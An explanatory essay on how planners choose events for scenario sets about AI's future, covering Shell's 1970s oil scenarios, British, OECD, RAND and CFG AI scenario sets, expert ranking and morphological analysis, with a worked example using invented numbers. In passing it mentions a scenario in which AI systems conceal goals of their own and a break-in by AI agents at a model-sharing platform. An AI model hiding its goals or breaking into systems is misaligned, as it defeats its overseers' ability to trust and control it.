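# How events are chosen for sets of scenarios about the future of AI

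## What a scenario set is and where events are chosen

A scenario set is a small group of stories, usually two to five, about how the future could unfold. Organisations use them to test their plans or challenge their assumptions. Companies and governments have used such sets since the decades after the Second World War, and several governments now have one about artificial intelligence. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five versions of the year 2030. In the mildest, AI progress slows down. In the most extreme, AI systems outperform experts at nearly every mental task and conceal goals of their own. Someone had to choose which events to include, such as a market correction in 2028, and which to leave out, even though some of those may be just as possible.

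The choice of events can directly affect where money goes. In 2016, the engine maker Rolls-Royce required every investment proposal to take account of three scenarios that a group of managers had drafted in a three-day workshop. The company rejected proposals that did not, according to Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*. This requirement did not cover dangers that appeared in none of the three scenarios.

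In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed 77 published definitions and found more agreement on what a scenario is than complaints in the field suggest. A scenario is a story about the future, driven by forces largely outside its users' control. It should be plausible, and it belongs to a set of scenarios that differ meaningfully from one another. It may or may not be assigned a probability.

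A forecast is a probability, or a range of values, for a stated event by a stated date. "There is a 20% chance that someone steals a leading AI model by the end of 2030" is a forecast. A scenario that includes the same theft would describe who stole the model, what they did with it and how governments reacted, and it could be worth reading even if the theft were unlikely.

A candidate event is a development, such as the theft, that planners might write into one or more scenarios. A driver is a factor whose different outcomes separate one scenario from another. The pace of AI progress is a driver in the British set because it is slow in two scenarios and very fast in another.

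### Shell's oil scenarios

A widely cited case is Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s, and much of what people know about it comes from Pierre Wack, the economist who directed the work. Shell had been planning with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. The first set of scenarios Wack's team made for the whole group was respectable work, but top management could not use it. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that the four scenarios were a future without surprises, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing states took, a period of low growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power.

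The team then asked what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend much more revenue, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. No country had both ample oil and ample use for the proceeds, so none had a good reason to pump enough to meet the forecast demand. The planners concluded that a disruption of supply was a "predetermined element", meaning a consequence of things that had already happened or almost certainly would. Only its timing, its size and people's reactions remained uncertain.

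In September 1972, Shell's planners showed management six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, a disruption arrived in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. Private enterprise found a solution in one, governments did in another, and nobody did in the third. The B family assumed that enough energy would somehow be available. One of these scenarios, B3, needed what the planners called three miracles: vast discoveries in all the oil regions at once, producers happy to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of the necessary discoveries in each region, but only a very small chance of them in all regions together.

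Nobody on the team believed in B3. They wrote it to spell out what Shell's managers had to believe if they meant to keep building refineries and ordering tankers as before. Wack credits the B family with winning top management's attention, but at most a third of the company's critical decision centres really acted on what they had heard. The team dropped the B family for 1973, partly because the economy was booming and a decade of low growth no longer looked credible. In the new set, they assumed the disruption would happen and called it "the rapids". They added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years, so that Shell could estimate how much it would regret preparing too early. The oil embargo came that October, well before the date in the A scenarios.

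Wack was describing his own success, a dozen years later. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), treats the story of corporate foresight as largely a myth that management writers built up afterwards. She argues from Shell's scenario archives that the scenarios were also tools of influence. Planners took the early ones to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Later ones presented the oil multinationals as guardians of a common good.

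The two accounts are more compatible than they might seem. Wack himself writes that Shell advised the governments of the main consuming countries about what it saw coming. He also admits that most decision centres did not act, a detail that someone inventing a legend would be unlikely to include.

### What a set is for

Shell's planners wanted their scenarios to do several jobs, which call for different events. *Scenario types and techniques* (Lena Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) examines about 70 studies and describes how a project's goal shapes its process, which in turn shapes what ends up in the stories.

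The British AI set is for testing plans, so it leaves out any new British government policy. A scenario in which Parliament had already passed a sensible law couldn't be used to test whether Britain needs that law. The Government Office for Science had followed the same rule in its earlier set, made in 2023, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* acknowledges that leaving out government action makes all the futures difficult. A reader who took them for a forecast would therefore be too pessimistic.

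Other sets are meant to widen their readers' view. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four scenarios to help officials question their assumptions, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five, chosen partly for being thought-provoking and diverse. An event that readers already expect does little to widen their view, however likely it is, but an event like B3, which nobody expects once they have seen it written down, can widen it a good deal.

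By contrast, a planner who wants to predict the future has good reason to choose likely events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote its scenario *AI 2027* as a prediction and calls it a "descriptive forecast". The group announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that its next scenario will be "prescriptive" and show roughly how the US government should act as AI takes off. That scenario will centre on a government's own policy, the kind of event that British officials removed. This is advocacy, but the group also regards it as a test, because it thinks many proposals fail when their supporters try to describe a plausible world in which those proposals help.

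Whether a scenario set includes an event, such as a binding agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of AI models, can depend on what the set is for. Someone trying to predict 2030 would probably leave the agreement out. A campaigner for such an agreement would build the whole story around it. A British official testing a plan could include it because Britain does not control it, and should include it if the plan would have to change as a result.

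Readers sometimes treat scenarios as predictions even when they are not meant that way. Former Shell insiders Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", yet it is famous for seeming to predict the 1973 oil embargo.

### Where events enter and drop out

Building a scenario set takes roughly six steps: listing, scoring, screening, combining, writing and updating. Planners rarely follow them in strict order. Rolls-Royce went through them several times and cut 12 scenarios to three. The British AI sets are a convenient example because the Government Office for Science has published its method.

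The first step is to list possible events, and an event that nobody lists is unlikely to be chosen later. The office consulted more than 70 experts for the 2023 set. Even a long list can be unbalanced. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and that this skewed the list of capabilities the agency drew from them.

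Next, people score the items on the list, for instance by importance, uncertainty, likelihood or damage. The British office chose five factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Under this rule, an important but nearly certain development does not become a driver. If it appears at all, it belongs in the background of every scenario, much as the oil disruption did in Shell's 1973 set.

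Screening is cruder than scoring because a candidate either passes or fails. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks risks rather than producing scenarios, but it shows how much a screen can remove. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. The two-year limit alone excludes, as of today, an event that officials don't expect until 2030, however grave it would be. The decision to leave British policy out of the AI scenarios is also a screen, but it isn't based on likelihood.

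Combining one outcome from each factor produces a whole future. The five factors of 2023 each had two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and threw out 19 combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which eliminated the other eight.

Many events are chosen only when the narratives are written. In the 2026 scenario called *Slow Burn*, a market correction in 2028 drags on the economy and shifts developers' attention from research to products. In *Open Frontier*, progress slows because a geopolitical conflict has disrupted supply chains. The conflict has some basis in the drivers, one of which covers international rivalry and its effect on the supply of chips, but none of them covers a loss of investor confidence. The correction was apparently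 added because a story about slow progress needed events. Experts and peer reviewers went over the narratives, but that is a looser check than scoring and voting.

Finally, events are chosen when a scenario set is updated. For 2026 the office kept its drivers broadly the same but separated job losses from AI adoption, which brought the number of drivers to six. It rewrote all the narratives and added a scenario with new themes, *Augmented Growth*, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The office made the first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, so an event that became conceivable in 2024 could not be included until the 2026 update.

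### What makes a good scenario, and a good set

Most guides ask four things of a scenario. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, who had to define them sharply enough for a computer to apply, give the usual versions:

- It is plausible if it can happen, which does not mean that it is likely.
- It is consistent if its parts can hold together. An oil embargo that depends on a united cartel cannot continue after the cartel has split.
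- It is relevant if it bears on the decision that the organisation faces, so a scenario may be relevant to a finance ministry and useless to a hospital.
- It is challenging if it goes against what the organisation conventionally expects.

Plausibility is a troublesome criterion because it is hard to separate from probability. Ramírez and colleagues reject probabilities for scenarios, yet they explain "plausible" as "neither too improbable nor too familiar", and excluding what is "too improbable" sets a probability threshold without a number. Ordinary users may not distinguish much between the two words either. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which the values participants gave for "plausible" did not differ significantly from those they gave for "probable", while "surprising" drew more extreme answers. If this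 holds for planners at work, a workshop that asks only for plausible events will tend to get fairly probable ones.

Shell's B3 scenario poses another problem for the plausibility test. Wack calls its supply figures "clearly an impossibility", so a strict judge would have rejected it, yet it helped change managers' minds. Plausibility therefore seems a better criterion for sets meant to test plans than for sets meant to expose what people already assume.

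The scenarios in a set must differ in structure and not be variations on one base case. Wack dismissed pairs such as oil at $20 and oil at $40, which only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty. He warned, according to the profile *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, that scenarios arranged along a single line tempt managers to pick the middle one or split the difference. Either choice leaves them with a single forecast again. The OECD's four AI scenarios for 2030 may carry this risk, since its page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes them as running "from stalled to accelerated development".

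*Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* show the alternative. Both have the lowest score for AI capability, 1 out of 5. But in *Open Frontier* many companies and countries compete at the frontier of AI and malicious use is widespread, while in *Slow Burn* defences mostly keep up. A plan could do well in one and badly in the other, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

This variety has a practical limit. Looking back, Wack thought six scenarios were "far too many", and Ramírez and colleagues suggest between two and four. A set that small has to leave out most candidate events.

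### Six events for a government planning to 2030

A hypothetical government is preparing for the period to the end of 2030 and has six candidate events on its list. The numbers below are invented. The loss, in arbitrary units, is what the country would suffer if the event happened and the government had not prepared. The last column gives the share of that loss that preparation would avoid. Preparing for event F, for example, would reduce the loss from 50 to 15.

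| Candidate event | Probability by end of 2030 (invented) | Loss if unprepared (invented) | Share of loss avoided by preparing (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI automates most AI research | 0.60 | 40 | 0.3 |
| B: Taiwan's chip exports stop | 0.08 | 90 | 0.5 |
| C: The US and China agree binding limits on AI training | 0.07 | 20 | 0.5 |
| D: An AI-aided attack blacks out a national grid | 0.12 | 60 | 0.6 |
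| E: Investment in AI collapses | 0.25 | 30 | 0.4 |
| F: Thieves take a leading model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | 0.20 | 50 | 0.7 |

Several of the events could happen in the same year, or none of them, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

Suppose the government has room for three of these events in its scenarios. The simplest rule is to choose the three with the highest probabilities, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.20. That rule includes A, E and F and leaves out B, C and D.

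## Ranking events by impact and uncertainty with expert judgement

Participants in scenario workshops more often judge which developments would have the most impact and which are most uncertain, then build the scenarios around those that rank high on both, than simply pick the most probable events. Few workshops select by probability alone. The best-known method for ranking by impact and uncertainty is Intuitive Logics, which Derbyshire describes as standard in many fields.

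### From an issue to four stories

Intuitive Logics typically has eight stages. The hypothetical government with six candidate events would go through them like this:

1. The government settles the issue, which here is what the country should prepare for by the end of 2030. Experts contribute little, since the issue belongs to whoever has to decide.
2. Participants list driving forces that bear on the issue, such as the supply of chips, investors' confidence or security at AI companies. Experts supply breadth.
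3. They draw arrows between forces that influence one another and group them into clusters. Each cluster leads to one outcome, such as the number of serious AI-aided attacks in a year. Experts supply the claims about cause and effect.
4. For each cluster, experts describe the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, a word that participants in Derbyshire's experiment took to mean much the same as "probable".
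5. Experts rank the clusters by how uncertain the outcome is and how strongly it would affect the issue. The two that come highest go forward.
6. The facilitator crosses these two clusters to make a two-by-two matrix. Each of its four quadrants combines one extreme outcome from each cluster. This takes no new expertise, although an expert may object that a combination could never occur.
7. Participants add descriptors to each quadrant, meaning short notes on what the economy, politics or daily life would be like there.
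8. Someone writes up each quadrant as a story that explains how its two outcomes came about, and experts can check whether the chain of causes holds.

The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses a two-by-two grid of AI advancement and workforce readiness to produce four scenarios for jobs in 2030. The Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* describes one of them, "Stalled Progress", in which AI advances steadily but workers lack critical skills, productivity growth is patchy, and skilled trades become more valuable. According to O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future*, such a grid is meant to help an organisation find a strategy that improves its odds in all four quadrants, without having to decide in advance which one will happen.

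### Why near-certain developments go into every scenario

An axis is useful only if both of its ends are plausible. Suppose the government's experts became 95% sure that AI would automate most AI research by 2030. If they made this an axis, two of their four scenarios would assume an outcome they considered only 5% likely. It would make more sense to include the automation in all four scenarios and vary something else.

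In the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenario set, even the lowest score for capability means systems substantially more capable than today's, and the lowest score for adoption still means widespread use. AI writes nearly all code by 2030 in both scenarios where progress slows.

Experts can disagree about what is nearly certain, though. The British set takes it for granted that AI will become more capable, but *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), includes a scenario called "Progress Stalls", in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was when they wrote.

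Part of the explanation is that the OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, while the British set came out in June 2026 and could cite newer measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time in February 2026, up from tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024. AI has improved well beyond its October 2025 level, so progress can no longer stall at that level, although it could still stall at a higher one.

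### Scoring the six events

Workshops usually do the ranking in stage 5 by feel. Participants place notes on a chart with impact on one side and uncertainty on the other, and move them around until nobody objects. The British office's description of its own method gives no scores for this step. An explicit formula makes it easier to see how such a ranking works:

score = loss × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the event's probability, and P × (1 − P) is the variance of something that either happens or doesn't. The variance is largest when P is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. For the theft of a leading model (F), the score is 50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 8.0. The table applies the formula to the invented numbers for all six events. The last column uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, instead of the variance.

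| Candidate event | Loss if unprepared | P × (1 − P) | Loss × variance | Loss × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI automates most AI research | 40 | 0.240 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| F: Thieves take a leading model's weights | 50 | 0.160 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| B: Taiwan's chip exports stop | 90 | 0.074 | 6.6 | 24.4 |
| D: An AI-aided attack blacks out a grid | 60 | 0.106 | 6.3 | 19.5 |
| E: Investment in AI collapses | 30 | 0.188 | 5.6 | 13.0 |
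| C: The US and China agree binding limits | 20 | 0.065 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

The top three are now A, F and B. The stop in Taiwan's exports has replaced the investment collapse, which was the second most probable event. The export stop has only an 8% chance of happening, but it would do three times as much damage as the collapse.

The ranking is sensitive to the experts' probability estimates. If they lowered the probability of B from 8% to 7%, its score would fall to 5.9 and the grid attack would replace it. Hardly anyone can tell a 7% risk from an 8% one. If the probability of A rose to 95%, its score would drop from 9.6 to 1.9, and A would be left out of the stories unless someone wrote it into the background of all of them.

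Variance is also only one interpretation of "uncertain". The standard deviation is equally defensible, and using it moves B from third place to first and leaves A only 0.1 ahead of D. Some participants may mean that experts disagree. A panel whose members all say 50% has the same average as one split evenly between 5% and 95%, but only the second panel's members disagree. Other participants may mean that the evidence is thin. Derbyshire points out that current frameworks for risk assessment require assessors to judge how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. Unless a workshop agrees on one meaning, its participants will rank events on the same chart by different criteria.

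"Impact" also needs a definition. The formula counts only losses, so it ignores any benefits of an agreement between the United States and China. Similarly, the Government Office for Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its first set of scenarios, which it built quickly for the AI summit in November 2023.

In Intuitive Logics, experts rank clusters rather than single events, so the grouping in stage 3 can change the result. Suppose they group the grid attack and the theft as "security", and the loss of chips and the loss of investment as "inputs to AI". If they add up the scores, security gets 14.3 and inputs get 12.2, so those two clusters become the axes. The automation of AI research is left out, even though its score of 9.6 is the highest of any single event. If they had grouped it with the loss of investment as "pace of progress", that cluster would have come first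 with 15.2. Adding scores is crude, but people probably do something similar intuitively when they rate a cluster highly because it contains many events that worry them.

### Who chose the dimensions of recent AI sets

Recent AI sets have borrowed parts of this method, but their makers have chosen the dimensions in different ways. At one extreme, Snyder (2026) chose them alone for *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, published by the Wharton business school in November. He started from six months of news that seemed to point towards different futures, such as the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Starting from news keeps a set current, and one author can work much faster than a panel. However, it is easier to miss a development that has not yet made news, such as a sudden stop in Taiwan's chip exports.

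RAND, an American research organisation, used a larger group. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) consider the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They drafted scenarios from existing literature, then revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers.

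One axis is whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The other has four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development halts. Together they make eight scenarios, and Wack considered even six far too many.

Pavel and colleagues looked for the outcomes with the largest effects, including improbable ones, rather than the likeliest ones. They also favoured the first axis because American policy can influence it, for instance through export controls on chips. British officials, by contrast, kept British policy out of their scenarios. An axis that the government partly controls shows what is at stake in its choices, but is less useful for testing plans.

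The RAND set assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so it has no scenario in which the technology disappoints. It also has no separate scenario in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on everyone else. The report includes this outcome in the first two scenarios because such gains usually favour one side. That may be reasonable for an American reader, but a planner in Brazil or Britain might well consider this outcome the most important.

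The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures helped to draw up a list of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions (*Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary*, OECD, 2024). A survey on the list began in August 2023, and the organisers planned to use the results to create scenarios. By its fifth meeting, the group had narrowed the list and planned to prioritise the top ten of each (OECD, 2024). It then decided to explore how AI itself might develop before considering the effects on particular sectors and topics (OECD, 2025).

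The four scenarios that Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 differ along one dimension, the progress of AI capabilities. OECD staff drafted them using interviews, trend data and expert review. They kept all four because the evidence was too weak to discount any of them, and the experts they consulted agreed. The staff did not rank the scenarios or give them probabilities.

A single dimension leaves out a great deal. Of the six events, only the automation of AI research clearly fits on this one. Hobbs and colleagues add some variety with two variants of each scenario, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which progress continues but its results are uneven. But the variants are also about what AI can do, so they don't help a government worried about theft or a blackout.

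### What Delphi rounds can repair

When experts discuss a ranking in one room, the most senior or most confident person can sway everyone else. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and usually anonymously. The organiser then shows them the spread of answers, often with the reasons, and invites them to revise their answers. This continues for a few rounds, until the answers stop changing much.

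Suppose five experts estimate the chance that Taiwan's chip exports will stop, and answer 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 30%. The median is 8%, as in the table. The expert who answered 30% explains that insurers might refuse to cover ships long before any invasion, and the others realise they had considered only war. In the next round, the five answers are 5%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 30%. The median is now 12%, which raises the event's score from 6.6 to 9.5 and moves it from third place to second, just behind A.

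The expert at 30% might instead have no argument ready, see that everyone else is at 10% or below, and come down to 10%. The median would stay at 8%, but most of the disagreement would disappear even though nobody had learned anything. Anonymity protects people from a domineering colleague, but they can still feel uneasy about being far from the group. This is especially a problem for a workshop that measures uncertainty by disagreement, since an event could drop in the ranking merely because the panel had gone through another round.

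Further rounds also cannot add knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Pavel and colleagues looked for prominent commentators to interview, and they acknowledge that the set may reflect AI experts' technical focus and any blind spots they have. Grid engineers or shipping insurers might have produced different scenarios. At the OECD, the group that helped write the 131 items also took part in the survey about them, so an item its members had overlooked was unlikely to be added later. For its AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has used an expert group that it describes as "Delphi-inspired".

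Inviting more people helps only up to a point, because their answers won't reveal whether a dimension they weren't asked about is more important. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody was prepared to govern what was coming. The survey covered two dimensions for 2035: how widely the most advanced AI capabilities would spread and what form their governance would take.

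Experts may also agree because they have read the same things. The British and OECD sets both draw on METR's measurements, so they are less independent than they look. The British office worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body, and the OECD paper's acknowledgements include an expert from the same institute. The OECD says its scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. This overlap isn't improper, and a small field could hardly avoid it. But the British office warns that METR's tasks come from structured work such as software engineering and do not directly measure performance on messier work. If results on these tasks overstate AI's abilities, both sets could be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be poor evidence that either is right.

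### What two axes leave out

Even with a perfect ranking, the matrix has only two axes. If the government makes two of its six events into axes, the other four can each happen or not happen within every quadrant, which gives 16 possible versions of each story. The ranking doesn't determine which version to write, so the writer has to choose. On the World Economic Forum's axes, a breakthrough in automated research would fit under AI advancement, but theft, a blackout or a halt in chip exports wouldn't fit naturally on either axis.

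The two axes may also be correlated. Suppose each is equally likely to end high or low. If they are independent, each quadrant has a 25% chance. If both end high or both end low 90% of the time, those two quadrants have a 45% chance each and the other two have 5% each, so half of the scenarios cover only 10% of the probability.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are "not fully independent". For example, cheaper training would let more actors build powerful AI and would also make it harder for the United States to dominate. They address this by discussing in each scenario how the axes might influence each other. This is sensible, but it means the grid saves less work, because they have to argue for every combination separately.

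An unlikely quadrant can still be useful. The British scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will lead to wider adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if laws, organisations and culture hinder adoption. The five scenarios are little help to an official preparing for very capable AI that hardly anyone is allowed to use. In a set meant to test plans, such a combination may be worth including even if its probability is only 5%, provided that the planners have chosen it deliberately and can explain how it would come about.

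Sudden shocks are harder to place on an axis that runs from less to more, because an event such as a theft either happens or doesn't, and its date can matter as much as its size. In the British set, the lowest score for global cooperation includes disrupted supply chains for AI, which covers event B, but only as part of the general state of the world in 2030. A planner would also want to know whether exports might stop in 2027 or 2030, and whether there would be any warning.

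A set of scenarios can also include a shock at only one end of an axis. Both slow-progress scenarios in the British set contain a market correction in 2028, while the summaries of the three faster ones mention none. But investors can lose heavily on a technology that keeps improving, as many did with the internet in 2000. A department that tested its plans against all five summaries would not learn how it would cope with a crash during rapid progress.

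Writers can build a story around a shock instead. In "The Corked Bottle", one of the eight RAND scenarios, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. RAND has also run exercises in which the crisis itself is the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such exercise. Participants first learned from simulated intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it regarded as the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

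Their advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. A finished story about 2030 would be less likely to bring out this disagreement, because its readers would already know who had won. But each exercise covers only one crisis, so someone still has to choose which crisis to use.

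## Combining events into a few distinct scenarios

A two-by-two matrix covers only two drivers, which left most of the government's six events to the writer's discretion. Morphological analysis can include more. Planners list the possible states of each driver, form every combination, and remove those with incompatible states. Each extra two-state driver doubles the number of combinations, but the work of checking grows much more slowly because planners can check pairs of drivers instead of whole futures. Nine such drivers make 512 combinations but only 36 pairs. Deciding that a state of one driver is incompatible with a state of another removes a quarter of all the combinations.

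In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method to build five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. CFG also published a long account of their process, with definitions and exclusion rules, so an outsider can work out how much each step removed.

### From 25 parameters to nine

The team started with 25 "parameters", its word for drivers that either happen or don't. Each had to be capable of changing a major decision, such as where billions in AI investment go. The team then kept the parameters that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped those it considered too far "upstream", which matter mainly through their effects on other parameters, and those too far "downstream", which mostly follow from the others. Nine remained:

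- AI agents reliably carry out routine office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Someone knows how to align AI systems that are too capable for humans to check ("scalable alignment").
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
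- The weights of a very large model are publicly available.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other to powerful AI.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding restrictions on AI development.

The upstream parameters that Centre for Future Generations lists as dropped include a public backlash, a global recession, security at AI companies, and a Chinese move on Taiwan that severely disrupts the supply of chips. The downstream ones include job loss, which the team defined as a rise of at least 5 percentage points in American unemployment because of AI. (The published tables name 13 dropped parameters. With the nine survivors that makes 22, so three of the original 25 are missing.)

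Only three of the hypothetical government's six events are among the nine. The automation of AI research (A) and the binding agreement (C) are included, and the guardrails parameter roughly covers the attack on the grid (D). The team dropped the stop in Taiwan's chip exports (B) and security, which would have covered the theft of a leading model (F). It also dropped the global recession, the closest match to a collapse in AI investment (E).

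CFG reasoned that a Taiwan crisis could set off a recession, slow the growth of computing power and intensify the arms race, so its effects would show up in other parameters. Leaving the crisis out as a separate parameter avoids double counting, but it creates a problem for a government that has to decide whether to stockpile chips. The export stop would cause the largest loss on the government's list, and the method removed it because it affects so many other things.

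A dropped parameter can still appear as an event in a story. In "Hot War", one of CFG's storylines, China invades Taiwan and supply chains break down. But the invasion there is part of an arms race, so readers would have to work out separately what it would mean if AI progress had stalled.

### What the exclusion rules leave

Nine true-or-false parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team published four rules for discarding some of them. The last column below shows how many combinations remain if someone applies the rules strictly, one after another.

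| Excluded combination, as published | CFG's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment is less of a risk when AI is less capable | 384 |
| A US–China arms race without automated AI research | Governments would probably not race without very fast gains | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, with no multilateral agreement | Both cannot be true unless countries coordinate | 280 |
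| Powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails | Futures with misuse matter more to policymakers | 210 |

The first two rules allow 5 of the 8 combinations of research, alignment and arms race. The third allows 7 of the 8 combinations of front-runner, American lead and agreement, and the fourth allows 3 of the 4 combinations of open weights and guardrails. No rule applies to useful agents, so both versions of that parameter remain, and the final figure is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

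The rules therefore cut the number of combinations by a factor of about 2.4, to 210. The team then reduced these to roughly ten storylines through discussion, a further factor of about 21. So most of the narrowing came from judgement, even without counting the judgement that went into the rules.

The published rules left much to judgement, because they don't exclude some combinations that nobody would choose for a scenario set. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably complete a five-step office task. The first rule removes only futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, so alignment has been solved in every remaining future without automated research. The team presumably meant that alignment could be ignored in those futures.

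The team grouped the combinations by starting from situations it thought the set had to include. One was an arms race in which AI has automated research, the United States is barely ahead of China, and no treaty exists. Of the 210 combinations, 24 met those three conditions. The team then asked whether changing another parameter, such as the availability of open-weight models, would change the decisions a policymaker faced. If not, the variant did not get its own scenario. The test is sensible, but its result depends on which policymaker the team had in mind.

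CFG also chose its rule about open-weight models for usefulness. It left out futures where powerful open-weight models are available and large-scale misuse does not follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. A reader who doesn't know this could easily see the two together in every scenario and mistakenly conclude that one leads to the other. An official deciding whether to restrict open-weight models would want to see at least one future in which they did little harm.

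CFG gives the combination excluded by this rule as open-weight models = 1 and guardrails = 0, which contradicts its explanation of the rule. Guardrails = 0 means the safeguards are inadequate, so this combination describes the futures the team wanted to keep. The intended value was probably guardrails = 1. The count is 210 either way, but anyone who reused the rule as printed would throw out the wrong half. The guardrails parameter isn't a good fit anyway, since its definition covers closed models and biological design tools.

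CFG also defines the American lead inconsistently. Its table of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the rule describes a narrow lead as at least one year. The rule makes sense with the table's definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of everybody must also be a year ahead of China. With the other definition, the rule would exclude that ordinary case.

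These slips may not have affected the final scenarios much, because the team kept revising them. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in war, but some of the feedback suggested a long standoff, so they wrote both endings. Whether the race leads to war is not one of the nine parameters, though it may be the most important event in the set.

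The Centre for Future Generations' published scenarios share their opening years and then split, so it can present five scenarios in one place and ten "visions" in another, *The closing window for AI governance*. For instance, "The Plateau" ends either in "A Bright Winter", where a huge training run in 2027 disappoints and progress stalls, or in "Decentralised Mayhem", where cyber incidents hold progress back. The team considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it.

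The contributors included Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later led the OECD's working paper on AI trajectories, and members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. These sets therefore overlap, as the British and OECD ones do.

### A cut-off that aged badly

A yes-or-no parameter needs a cut-off, and a cut-off about AI can go out of date within months. CFG counted an open-weight model as "powerful" if its training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. This was a little over twice the largest training run CFG knew of at the time, which was xAI's Grok 3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

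In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Others may have used more, but a model can evidently be among the best in the world with less than a tenth of the training that CFG's definition requires.

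If a company published the weights of a model like that, a planner who followed the definition would still record that no powerful open-weight model existed, even though the risk CFG had in mind had arrived. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cyber capability of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

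CFG warns elsewhere that capability doesn't increase in proportion to training compute, partly because training methods improve. Defining "powerful" by what a model can do would have been safer, but capability is harder to measure, and a specific number of operations was presumably easier to agree on.

### Two British sets made in much the same way

The British government's scenarios avoid this problem because their definitions contain few numbers. In the 2026 set, the top score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open and closed systems are similarly capable. This description will still make sense in 2030, whatever training a model requires by then, although readers might disagree about whether the description has come true.

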